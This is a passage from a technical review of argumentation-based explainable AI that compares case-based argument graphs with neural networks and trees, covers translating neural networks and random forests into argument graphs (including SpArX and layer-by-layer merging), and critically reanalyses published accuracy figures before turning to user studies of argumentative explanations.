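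Reasoning by argument seems to have improved accuracy here, but the network was a weak baseline. In a later study, a network with no hidden layer reached 0.99 on the same mushroom data after training on only 200 examples. The 2018 baseline results are also odd. A network that used the autoencoder's weights scored about 0.75 with 5,000 training examples and about 0.61 with 6,000, although more data should not make a classifier so much worse.

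In *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues generalised the pipeline and compared it with decision trees that used the same features. On photographs of celebrities that people had annotated with 40 attributes, the argument graph distinguished men from women with 89 per cent accuracy, and the tree with 90 per cent. On a second set of annotated images, the graph distinguished people from other objects with 94 per cent accuracy, and the tree with 99 per cent. On short sentences from reviews, the graph's best F1 scores were 73.8 for films and 79.8 for phones, against 72.5 and 77.0 for trees. The graph was therefore up to five points less accurate than the trees on images, but its F1 scores on text were up to three points higher. All these figures come from the best-performing configurations.

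### Objects found in images

People had already extracted the features from those photographs, but SAA-CBR, which de Olim Gaul and colleagues built in 2025, starts from raw pixels. A neural module called slot attention divides an image into objects, and small networks label each object's shape, size, colour and material. AA-CBR then classifies the image from these labels.

The test images come from CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with a deliberately misleading pattern in the training data. Any image with a large cube and a large cylinder belongs to the first class. The large cubes in that class are always grey in the training and validation images, but can be any colour in the test images. A model that has learned to look for grey cubes will do well in validation and badly in the test. De Olim Gaul and colleagues used CLEVR-Hans3, which has three classes, and CLEVR-Hans7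 without one class, whose rule depends on the objects' relative positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7 (modified), test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a standard image network | 59.0 | 48.7 | 29.4 |
| Slot attention and a small network | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| OC-NAL: slot attention and learned ABA rules | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.8 |
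| SAA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| NS-CL: slot attention and a set transformer | 98.9 | 82.4 | 91.3 |

SAA-CBR easily beat ResNet18, but ResNet18 had barely learned the task. It reached only 59 per cent in validation, where the grey cubes would have helped it, so the misleading cubes cannot explain most of its failure. NS-CL is a more informative comparison because it also starts from slot attention but passes the objects to a neural network designed for unordered sets. NS-CL beat SAA-CBR by 7 points on one test and 28 on the other.

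Differences in training, rather than the use of argument, may explain part of that gap. NS-CL learned from the full training set, whereas SAA-CBR's graphs contained at most 900 representative cases, because the time to build a graph can grow with the cube of the number of cases. De Olim Gaul and colleagues also suggest that NS-CL benefited from training its parts together.

SAA-CBR's advantage was its resistance to misleading patterns in the CLEVR-Hans3 training data. Its accuracy fell by half a percentage point between validation and test, while NS-CL's fell by more than 16 points. This may be largely due to its choice of features. SAA-CBR combines properties into larger features, such as "small sphere" regardless of material, and searches for the useful combinations. If it selects "large cube" without a colour, it cannot learn to rely on the cubes being grey. Without these combinations,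 its test accuracy fell from 75.1 to 54.7 per cent.

Changing the argument graph affected accuracy much less. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) calls past cases that never affect a prediction "spikes", and brings them into the debate by letting cases with the same outcome support one another. Removing these supports from the paper's method, SAA-CBR, lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs.

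Language models can also extract the features. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) assign a language-model agent to each past case, which is written in ordinary prose. The agent judges whether its case is relevant to the new one and which of the new case's factors it shares, and AA-CBR then decides the new case. On invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, this method beat a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new application had many factors. The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched what AA-CBR would have decided from correctly identified factors, so it tested how well language models can supply AA-CBR's inputs or imitate it, not whether AA-CBR makes good credit decisions.

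### Learning the debate itself

An autoencoder keeps the features that help it reconstruct a mushroom, which may not be the ones that reveal poison. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore train the features and the argument graph together. Their model, Gradual AA-CBR, turns the casebase into a QBAF whose attacks and supports also have weights. It begins by giving each case x a single score, a weighted sum of its d features:

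h(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Training sets the weights θ, so an irrelevant feature, such as the day of the week on which a killing happened, can end up with a weight near 0. The same score determines the case's base score and how "exceptional" it is compared with another case. With S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the formulas are:

base score of x = S(θ_s × h(x))
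exceptionality of a over b = S(T × (h(a) − h(b)))

Here θ_s is another learned number, and the designers choose T. If T is 1 and a scores 2 more than b, the exceptionality of a over b is 0.88 and that of b over a is 0.12.

Cases with different outcomes attack each other, and cases with the same outcome support each other. An attack or support is stronger when its source is more exceptional, and weaker when a suitable third case lies between the two. Where two cases would affect each other, the program keeps only the stronger relation. The new case attacks each past case with a weight equal to the new case's exceptionality over that past case, minus 1, so it has almost no effect on a past case that scores far below it and nearly cancels one that scores far above it.

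Instead of one default case, there is a target argument for each possible class. A target starts at 0.5 and ends at:

strength = max(0, base score + sum of (weight × strength) over its attackers and supporters)

If a target starts at 0.5 and has a supporter of strength 0.6 and weight 0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.8 and weight −0.25, it would end at 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.6. The program predicts the class whose target ends strongest. This allows more than two classes, which AA-CBR's single default does not. Like DF-QuAD, this calculation is differentiable, so the program can learn the weights from its wrong predictions.

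However, "irrelevant" no longer means what it meant in symbolic AA-CBR, where a past case drops out if it has a feature the new case lacks. In the self-defence acquittal example, if training gives self-defence a weight of 2 and a killing at night a weight of 3, a new defendant who killed at night but not in self-defence scores 1 more than the acquitted one. With T at 1, the new case attacks the acquittal with a weight of only −0.27, so the acquittal still counts in the new defendant's favour even though he did not act in self-defence. A reader who expects the symbolic rule would misunderstand the graph.

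### What the first results measured

Gould and Toni compared the whole family with a neural network on four small datasets. The figures are the accuracies they report. AA-CBR and ANNA need yes-or-no features and two classes, so they could not run on the datasets in the last two rows.

| Dataset | AA-CBR | ANNA | Gradual AA-CBR | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
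| Glioma (grade of brain tumour) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Breast Cancer | – | – | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Iris (species of flower) | – | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Scores on the mushroom data rise from 0.48 for AA-CBR to 0.98, but AA-CBR scores low because it gives the default answer nearly every time. Each mushroom has exactly one value for each attribute, so with no features removed, all mushrooms have the same number of features. A past case can attack another only if it has all of the other's features and at least one more, so no past mushroom can attack another. The new mushroom also rules out every past one that differs from it in any way, which leaves almost nothing that can defeat the default case.

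The numbers fit this explanation. Duch, in *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks*, reports that 48.2 per cent of the mushrooms are not edible, so a program that called all of them poisonous would have an accuracy of about 0.48. It would find every poisonous mushroom and no edible one, so its average recall would be 0.50. Gould and Toni report the same average recall for AA-CBR. ANNA drops some features, so the remaining sets differ in size and cases can attack one another again. Its 0.84 is lower than in 2018, probably because it had 200 training examples instead of several thousand.

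The network in the last column is a linear classifier, about the simplest kind of neural network. It has no hidden layer and picks the class with the highest weighted sum of features. Gradual AA-CBR roughly matched it, which shows that an argument graph can do as well as a linear classifier on easy data. The test sets had only 114 tumours for Breast Cancer and 30 flowers for Iris, so a three-point gap on Breast Cancer is three or four tumours.

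Gradual AA-CBR also often fails to learn at all. Training starts from random weights, and from most starts the model assigns every example to the same class and may never recover. Gould and Toni found that it learned from 79 per cent of the starting weights they tried on Iris, 16 per cent on Breast Cancer and 11 per cent on Glioma. At 11 per cent, it would take 26 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The table shows the best results observed, so it omits these failures.

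### Fewer cases and fewer cycles

Gradual AA-CBR turns every training example into an argument and needs a weight for every pair of arguments. With 30,000 examples, that is 900 million weights. Deep Arguing, a system from May 2026, first reduces the casebase by clustering each class into five groups and keeping the example nearest the centre of each. A task with two classes therefore needs only ten past cases.

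Deep Arguing also compares cases by a list of 64 or 128 learned numbers instead of a single score, and it can use a deep network to produce them. Two further changes deal with cycles, which can keep strengths from settling. One is a penalty during training:

penalty = trace(e^(A∘A)) − n

A is the table of weights between the n past cases, A∘A squares each entry, and the trace adds up the weighted routes that return to their starting point. If two cases attack each other with weight −1, the penalty is 1.09. It falls to 0.06 if both weights are −0.5, and to 0 if only one case attacks the other. Training therefore discourages cycles but does not guarantee that none remain.

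The other change is a fixed number of reasoning steps, from 5 on Glioma to 90 on Chess. If the strengths are still changing at that limit, the program uses their current values. An explanation of such a verdict would have to mention the limit, because one more step could give different strengths.

The table compares Deep Arguing with neural networks that use the same feature extractor and with decision trees at most ten questions deep. The scores are F1 percentages, averaged over classes and five runs.

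| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Network | Difference | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | −0.2 | 78.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 76.8 | 77.4 | −0.6 | 72.3 |
| Chess (endgames) | 75.9 | 82.4 | −6.5 | 56.5 |
| Covertype (forests) | 67.1 | 67.3 | −0.2 | 54.2 |
| Glioma | 82.3 | 81.4 | +0.9 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 76.7 | 77.9 | −1.2 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | +1.3 | – |
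| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | +2.8 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 84.8 | 81.4 | +3.4 | – |

On the tabular datasets other than Chess, reasoning by argument lowered accuracy by at most about one point. These datasets are much larger and harder than Iris, so this is the best evidence so far that the loss can be small. Deep Arguing also beat the trees on all six tabular datasets, though only narrowly on Adult and Glioma. Trees still have one advantage for readers, which is that they test the original features, such as a person's age.

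Chess is the exception. The task is to predict, in 18 classes, how quickly White can win with a king and rook against a king. Moving one piece by one square can change the answer, so five typical positions per class may represent the rest poorly. If so, the loss in accuracy comes from shrinking the casebase and might disappear with more cases, though the graph would be larger.

The gains on images are less impressive than they look. The networks' results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had a standard deviation of about five points between runs, which is larger than the differences in the table. Tuning Deep Arguing took 72 hours of computing and 16 hours of the researchers' time. The networks were then trained with the same settings where possible, and those settings may not suit them.

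For CIFAR-10, the researchers first trained a 32-layer image network in the usual way, with a linear layer at the end to choose the class. They then replaced that layer with new parts that set base scores and weights, and trained only those parts, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The network had therefore already learned to separate ships from trucks as a conventional classifier before the new parts were trained. The new parts also have three hidden layers each, where the original had a single linear layer, and this extra capacity could account for the gain of 1.3 points.

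Both models were also much less accurate than this kind of network can be. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced these networks, reported that a 32-layer version misclassified only 7.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images after training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. The network that Deep Arguing narrowly beat was about ten percentage points less accurate. Nobody has shown that an argument graph would match the accuracy of a better network.

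### How one method scored both 86 and 34 per cent

Deep Arguing also tested Gradual AA-CBR, which ran out of memory on five of the six tabular datasets and scored 34.1 per cent on Glioma. Gradual AA-CBR's own paper reports an F1 of 0.86 on Glioma, so one of the two figures seems to need correcting.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each paper reports its results. The 0.86 is the best run observed, while the 34.1 is an average of five. A program that always named the same one of two equally common classes would have an average F1 of 33 per cent, so all five runs had probably got stuck on one class. That is what one should expect from a model that learns from only 11 per cent of starting weights. The chance that five runs all fail is 0.89⁵, or about 56 per cent. If successful runs score 86 and failed ones 33, the long-run average is:

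0.11 × 86 + 0.89 × 33 = 39 per cent

The set-ups also differed in ways that could have made failure more likely. Gould and Toni trained for 6,000 passes through the data, while the later comparison used Deep Arguing's settings, with 32 passes on Glioma. The later version put a deeper network in front of the graph, but still reduced each case to one number. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 839 patients and 23 features for Glioma. Gould and Toni left out age and race because AA-CBR and ANNA cannot use them. The training, validation and test sets they describe add up to only 569 patients, which is also the size of the Breast Cancer dataset.

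Both figures can therefore be correct. Gradual AA-CBR can reach 0.86 after a lucky start, while somebody who trained it a few times in the later set-up would get 34.1. Deep Arguing is more reliable, averaging 82.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, although that average is lower than Gradual AA-CBR's best run.

### What the learned features hide

Accuracy has improved as models have given up features that people can read. In ANNA's graph, one mushroom defeats another because it has a further named property, such as a particular odour. In Deep Arguing's graph, one image attacks another because a network has placed it further from the centre of the data in a space of learned numbers. In one example, the model classified an image as a ship and treated the only ship photographed from above, and all but one of the trucks in the casebase, as irrelevant to it. The graph shows only which cases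 the model excluded, so a viewer cannot tell whether the reason was the camera angle or something else, such as the colour of the water.

The base scores don't help in this example because they are all 1. The picture also leaves out weak relations and the other eight classes, since the full graph of 50 past cases is hard to follow. The graph accurately shows how the comparisons between cases led to "ship", but the comparisons remain as opaque as in any other image network.

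None of the published comparisons shows how much the arguments contribute to accuracy, because the learned features might be good enough for almost any classifier to succeed with them. A better test would feed the features of a strong, frozen image model to four classifiers: a linear layer, a small neural network with as many parameters as Deep Arguing's, a program that copies the class of the most similar past case, and the argument graph. Researchers should tune all four with equal effort and report every run, including the failures.

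The task should have many classes. With 1,000 classes and five cases for each, the graph would have 5,000 past cases and about 25 million possible relations, a far harder test of the training method than the 50 cases for CIFAR-10. The task should also include images where a shortcut learned in training no longer works, like the coloured cubes in CLEVR-Hans. If the graph were no more accurate than copying the most similar case, the attacks and supports would be adding little. If it were less accurate than the small neural network, the difference would directly measure the accuracy lost by reasoning through arguments.

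## Can a translation be both exact and readable? Neural networks as argument graphs

Replacing a neural network with an argument graph can reduce accuracy. Translating the network into a graph avoids that risk, because the network still makes the decisions and the graph only explains them. One common type of network can be translated exactly, so a complete post-hoc explanation is possible. But the exact graph has an argument for every neuron, so researchers have also developed an approximate version that merges neurons until people can read the graph. Comparing the two versions shows fairly directly how much faithfulness the graph loses when it is made readable.

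### Neurons as arguments

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network whose neurons form layers, with connections running only from each layer to the next. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons before it by learned weights, adds up the results together with a learned constant called its bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, points out that a gradual semantics works in much the same way, and matches the two part by part:

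- A neuron becomes an argument, and its activation becomes the argument's final strength.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. Both keep their weights.
- The bias determines the base score, which is S(bias), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With v₀ as the base score, the semantics is:

aggregation: total = sum of (weight × strength) over all attackers and supporters
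influence: strength = S(ln(v₀ / (1 − v₀)) + total)

The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias, so the second line is the neuron's own formula. Inputs have no attackers or supporters, so they keep their values.

A staircase light with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. A small network with two inputs (1 for up, 0 for down), two hidden neurons and one output can predict whether the light is on.

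| Argument | Bias | Base score | Incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one up | −3 | 0.047 | +6 from each switch |
| Both up | −9 | 0.0001 | +6 from each switch |
| Light on | −3 | 0.047 | +6 from "at least one up", −6 from "both up" |

With only the first switch up, the strengths are:

at least one up: S(−3 + 6) = 0.953
both up: S(−9 + 6) = 0.047
light on: S(−3 + 6 × 0.953 − 6 × 0.047) = 0.919

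With both switches up, the hidden arguments have strengths of 1.000 and 0.953, and "light on" falls to 0.062, the same as with both switches down. The graph explains the rule well by showing that a raised switch is a reason to think the light is on, unless the other switch is up too. One fixed score per switch could not express this, because raising a switch turns the light on in some cases and off in others.

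An MLP has no cycles, so one pass from the inputs to the outputs computes every strength, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Potyka proves that the strengths in a graph with cycles converge if W × P < 4, where W is the largest absolute weight and P is the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has. The 4 comes from the slope of S, which never exceeds 1/4. This bound can't be raised much, because in a graph with weights of 0.7 and six attackers and supporters per argument, W × P is 4.2 and the strengths eventually alternate between two states.

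Potyka also gives a bound on how many rounds the calculation needs to get within a distance ε of the final strengths:

rounds > log ε / log(W × P / 4)

The formula implies that larger weights increase the number of rounds needed, although Potyka remarks that they reduce it. Getting within 0.001 takes 10 rounds if W × P is 2, and 273 if it is 3.9.

### Exact, but easy to misread

Potyka's semantics satisfies almost all the principles used to compare gradual semantics, including strict monotonicity, which DF-QuAD does not satisfy. The exception is an argument with a base score of exactly 0 or 1, because attacks and supports cannot change its strength. This hardly matters for a trained network, since a finite bias never produces either value.

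Base scores could also mislead a reader. A base score normally represents how plausible an argument is before the debate, but here it is only a neuron's bias in another form, so the base score of 0.047 for "light on" does not mean that lights are rarely on. Supports could mislead too, because many networks accept negative inputs, such as an income measured relative to the average. If a positive weight connects income to a neuron, the graph shows a support, yet a below-average income lowers the neuron's activation.

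Readers also need to know which formula the graph uses. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* describes a claim about AI and employment with a base score of 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a third semantics. (The paper reports 0.62 for Potyka's semantics, but the formula gives 0.35.)

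Potyka concluded that neural networks remain "difficult to understand due to their size and density" even when translated into argument graphs. A network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each becomes a graph with 2,000 hidden arguments and more than 193,000 attacks and supports. The translation also covers only MLPs. The transformers behind current language models multiply activations by one another, which a graph with fixed weights cannot represent.

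### Merging neurons that behave alike

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, shrink the network before they translate it:

1. Run a dataset through the network and record every hidden neuron's activation on every case.
2. Within each layer, group neurons with similar activations into a chosen number of clusters.
3. Replace each cluster with a single neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are the averages for the cluster, and its outgoing weights are the sums.
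4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

The last step is exact, so all the approximation happens in the merging. DAX also displays hidden layers, but it selects the strongest neurons, whereas SpArX combines them all. To explain a single prediction, SpArX calculates the merged weights differently, giving similar cases more influence and accounting for how active each neuron is in them.

Suppose the network for the staircase light has four hidden neurons. Two detect whether at least one switch is up, one with weights of 5.5 and 6.5 on the switches and the other with 6.5 and 5.5. The other two detect whether both switches are up, and they have the same pairs of weights. The biases are as before, and the weights to the output are +3, +3, −3 and −3. Merging each pair of neurons produces the two-neuron network above. With one switch up, the original network gives 0.914 and the merged one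 0.919. With both up or both down, the two networks give the same output.

If a user wants a single hidden argument, its weight to the output is 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, because the supports and attacks cancel out. "Light on" then stays at 0.047 for every switch setting, so in this graph the light never comes on.

### Three measures

Ayoobi and colleagues evaluate such explanations with three measures, each of which should be low. Input-output unfaithfulness compares the outputs of the two networks. Structural unfaithfulness compares each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. Cognitive complexity multiplies together the numbers of hidden arguments in the layers, K₁ to K_d:

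input-output unfaithfulness = sum over cases and outputs of (original − merged)²
structural unfaithfulness = sum over cases and all hidden and output neurons of (original − merged)²
cognitive complexity = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_d

For the staircase light, with each of the four switch positions counted once, the results are:

| Hidden arguments | Input-output unfaithfulness | Structural unfaithfulness | Cognitive complexity |
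|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no merging) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0046 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.12 | 1 |

Two hidden arguments are clearly the best choice here, but both kinds of unfaithfulness depend on the dataset. If people in the house always moved both switches together, the data would contain only two of the four positions. The graph with one hidden argument would then have an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.0004, although it is wrong whenever exactly one switch is up.

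Cognitive complexity counts the routes through the hidden layers, as a rough guide to reading effort. A graph with 400 hidden arguments in one layer scores 400, but a graph with 20 layers of 20 scores 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. The measure does not count inputs, so a graph with 4 inputs can score the same as one with 100. Computing it involves no human readers, and Ayoobi and colleagues left studies with people to future work.

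They found that SpArX explained whole networks more faithfully than HAP, which shrinks networks by pruning them, and single predictions more faithfully than LIME.

SpArX had an advantage in both comparisons. It clusters neurons by their activations, which is close to what structural unfaithfulness measures, so one would expect it to do well on that measure. LIME has no hidden neurons, so only the outputs can be compared. There, LIME usually fits a linear model, whereas SpArX's explanation is itself a small neural network. A linear model fitted equally to all four positions of the light switches would give both switches a weight of zero. LIME does better by giving nearby cases more weight, but it still cannot represent "both up". LIME's explanation is also much shorter, a benefit not reflected in either unfaithfulness measure.

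### Compressing one layer at a time

SpArX clusters every layer using activations from the original network. But merging the first layer changes the second layer's inputs, so errors can build up in deep networks. In *ILLC*, Kim and Lee (2025) merge the first layer, run the data through the resulting network, and cluster the second layer using the new activations. They repeat this through the last hidden layer.

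They tested this on networks of nine sizes, at a compression rate of 80 per cent. The table shows some of the results for explanations of whole networks.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Input-output, SpArX | Input-output, layer by layer | Structural, SpArX | Structural, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.3335 | 0.3327 |
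| 10 × 100 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 20 × 100 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |
| 20 × 500 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.2621 | 0.2604 |

For the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell by about 21 per cent and structural unfaithfulness by about 6 per cent. Kim and Lee give the first improvement as 26 per cent because they divide by the new value instead of the old one. They also report that both measures improved for every network size, but the printed input-output figures are unchanged for three of the nine sizes. In explanations of single predictions, structural unfaithfulness for the 20 × 100 network rose from 0.5459 to 0.5517.

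The evidence comes from a preprint that used one dataset of 569 breast tissue samples, so it is too early to say how general the improvement is. The idea is sensible, though, and it adds no arguments to the graph.

The larger differences in the table are between narrow and wide networks. If 80 per cent compression leaves a fifth of the neurons, a layer of 100 keeps 20 and a layer of 500 keeps 100. The wide networks' explanations are much more faithful partly because they contain five times as many arguments. Even after compression, the 20 × 100 network has 400 hidden arguments and 7,600 attacks and supports between hidden layers. Kim and Lee do not show an argument graph for any of their networks, and one of that size would be hard to read.

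### Do the important arguments stay important?

Similar activations do not guarantee that the merged graph identifies the right reasons. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. They gave every argument in the full graph a gradient score and every attack and support a Shapley score, averaged the scores within clusters, and compared the averages with the merged graph's scores.

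Merging neurons largely preserved the ranking of arguments by score. Both measures of rank correlation stayed above 0.78 at every level of merging. With half the neurons merged away, between 64 and 73 per cent of the ten highest-scoring arguments were still in the top ten.

Attacks and supports did much worse. Only 23 to 62 per cent of the top ten stayed there, and even light merging moved the average attack or support by about 30 per cent of the ranking, close to the 33 per cent or so expected from shuffling a long list at random. Peacock and colleagues conclude that merging does not preserve these scores well. This is a problem for an argumentative explanation, because the attacks and supports are what distinguish it from a list of important neurons.

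The result may look worse than it is. Peacock and colleagues used a different kind of score for attacks and supports, estimated it by sampling, and tested it on much smaller networks. They found rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 for attacks and supports. Correlations that high are inconsistent with a nearly random ranking unless many scores were tied, perhaps close to zero. The highest survival rates, however, may overstate how well the method works. On COMPAS, the share that stayed in the top ten rose from 31 to 62 per cent as merging increased, probably because fewer attacks and supports were left. If only 20 remain, two random lists of ten drawn from them will share five on average.

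### Random forests: readable arguments, hard questions

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each rule in a tree already has a meaning, such as "if symptom A is present, the diagnosis is positive", so nobody has to work out what the arguments stand for. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2023), in *Explaining Random Forests Using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks*, turn a forest into a graph with three layers:

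- Feature arguments stand for values or ranges, such as "aged 35 or under". Those for the same feature attack one another, and each attacks every rule it contradicts.
- Rule arguments stand for the rules in the trees. Each supports the class it predicts and attacks the others.
- Class arguments stand for the possible answers. The semantics accepts a class if its accepted supporters outnumber the attackers that it has not rejected.

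Two theorems relate the graph to the forest. The first is that the graph is correct, meaning that when it accepts a class, the forest chooses that class for the corresponding inputs. The second is that the graph is complete, meaning that it represents every input on which the forest reaches a decision. These properties resemble soundness and completeness for schedulers and logic programs, and a forest's graph can have both.

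The translation is exact for two classes, but with three or more, the theorems also require the winning class to have more than half the votes. For example, if seven trees split their votes 3, 2 and 2, the forest chooses the first class. In the graph, that class has three accepted supporters and four accepted attackers, so the semantics rejects it.

The main difficulty is answering questions about the graph. A program can build the graph in quadratic time, but deciding whether a forest can ever produce a tie is NP-complete, even if every feature is yes-or-no and no tree has more than four rules. Counting the tied inputs is #P-complete, which is generally harder. Potyka and colleagues therefore estimate the answers by sampling from a Markov network, a probabilistic model built from the same forest. The network counts the votes directly, so the problem with three classes does not affect it.

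The sampling looks for two kinds of reason. A reason is 0.9-sufficient for a class if 90 per cent of the inputs that match it get that class, and 0.9-necessary if 90 per cent of the inputs in that class match it. Inputs that produce a tie do not count. On the mushroom data, a foul odour was 0.99-sufficient for "poisonous", and the absence of a foul odour was 0.98-necessary for "edible". Both reasons are short and clear, but the sampling gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real mushroom has. The 0.99 therefore describes how the forest classifies inputs, not how likely a real foul-smelling mushroom is to be poisonous.

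Other reasons are less natural. For one species of iris, an almost sufficient reason was a sepal length between 5.45 and 5.5 together with a petal length between 2.64 and 2.75. These ranges come from where the trees happen to split the data. A botanist could easily check them but would learn little about irises.

Rago and colleagues classify this work as "approximate", along with an earlier method that represents groups of neurons as arguments. Their label covers exact as well as partial translations, unlike the 2021 survey's label.

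### Does a merged neuron mean anything?

Unlike an argument about petal length, a merged neuron does not refer to anything people can measure. The names "at least one up" and "both up" came from knowing how a staircase light works, since the network contains only numbers.

In larger networks, a cluster of neurons may have no good name. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes how networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. SpArX cannot separate these concepts. If a neuron responds to both late payments and a certain postcode, the other neurons in its cluster will probably respond to both.

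Researchers could use the features learned by a sparse autoencoder as arguments, instead of merged neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that such features can be easier to interpret than neurons. But an autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, so using its features would introduce a new source of error.

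None of the three measures for SpArX shows whether a merged neuron corresponds to a real part of the network's reasoning. Intervening on the network would be a better test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines causal abstraction as a mapping from low-level to higher-level variables that preserves causal relationships, and notes that researchers often use interventions to check such interpretations. For SpArX, one could copy a whole cluster's activations from one case into another and check whether the output changes as the merged graph predicts.

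To test this on the staircase light, we start with one switch up and replace the activations of the two "both up" neurons with those from a case where both switches are up. The original network's output falls from 0.914 to 0.046 and the merged network's falls from 0.919 to 0.047, so the merged argument passes.

The single hidden argument fails the same kind of test. When both switches are down and all four hidden activations are replaced with those from a case with one switch up, the original network's output rises from 0.062 to 0.914, while the merged network's stays at 0.047. The choice of inserted values matters, because if all four activations were set to 1, both networks would output 0.047 and the bad merge would pass.

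Peacock and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on larger networks. They calculated how to change the weights of a merged graph to reach a chosen output, then spread those changes over the original network. The original network's output moved closer to the target in 80 to 99.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of merging, but reached it in only 2 to 21 per cent. The merged graph predicted the direction of the change much better than its size.

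A clustering that passes an intervention test may not be the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses simple true-or-false functions to show that more than one explanation of a network can meet existing criteria. Researchers should therefore also report whether other clusterings pass and, if so, whether they explain the same decision differently.

Researchers could separately test whether the merged neuron means anything to a reader. They could show people the cases that activate it most, ask them to name what the cases have in common, and check whether other people can use that name to predict which new cases will activate it. They should repeat this with randomly chosen clusters of neurons of the same size. People are good at finding patterns, so a plausible name is weak evidence unless it predicts better than the names given to the random clusters.

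## Do argumentative explanations help the people who read them?

Asking people to name merged neurons would test one part of an argument graph. Every approach in this field relies on the broader assumption that people understand reasons for and against a conclusion more easily than other kinds of explanation. Few studies have tested this assumption, and they measured quite different things.

### Why arguments might suit people

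The social-science case starts with Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning is largely argumentative, and Antaki and Leudar's similar claim about explanation. Van Lente's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (2022), makes a more specific case using Tim Miller's review of social-science research. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive (why this happened and not something else), selected (a few causes out of many) and social (adapted to the listener).

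Arguments can supply all three. In one of van Lente's examples, a proponent argues that a mushroom is poisonous because it smells foul. An opponent replies that it is white, and white mushrooms are usually edible. The proponent answers that it also has a knobbed cap, and such mushrooms are always poisonous. The reader learns why the mushroom is classified as poisonous and what evidence suggested it was edible. A program can shorten the exchange for a novice or extend it for an expert.

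But people explain things in some ways that a machine should not copy. They tend to pick out abnormal causes, even when ordinary ones mattered more, and van Lente warns that faithfulness plays no role in Miller's three properties. Arguments can also persuade as well as explain. "It smells foul, so it is poisonous" explains something to a listener who already believes that the mushroom is poisonous, but it persuades one who does not yet believe this. Someone reading a classifier's output usually doesn't know whether it is right, so an argument for it is likely to partly explain the output and partly persuade them that it is correct.

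The thesis also presents a method that builds arguments from a classifier's behaviour. The method's predictions matched the classifiers' in 95 per cent of cases on average, and a single argument was always enough to preserve its prediction. However, according to van Lente's analysis, a single argument cannot be contrastive, so the shortest explanation loses the counterarguments that made the approach attractive. Van Lente did not test the explanations with users, but recommends doing so.

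### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation can succeed in several ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another:

- Liking: readers rate the explanation as clear, satisfying or trustworthy.
- Understanding: readers can answer questions about the system correctly, for example by predicting its output.
- Warranted trust: readers follow the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong.
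- Better decisions: readers get more answers right than they would have without the explanation.

Even warranted trust does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reader who always follows it also gets 80 right. A more critical reader might overrule 15 of the 20 wrong answers but also 15 of the 80 right ones. This reader follows only 5 wrong answers instead of 20, but still gets 80 questions right, 65 by following the system and 15 by overruling it.

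### Comprehension and trust in studies of argument graphs

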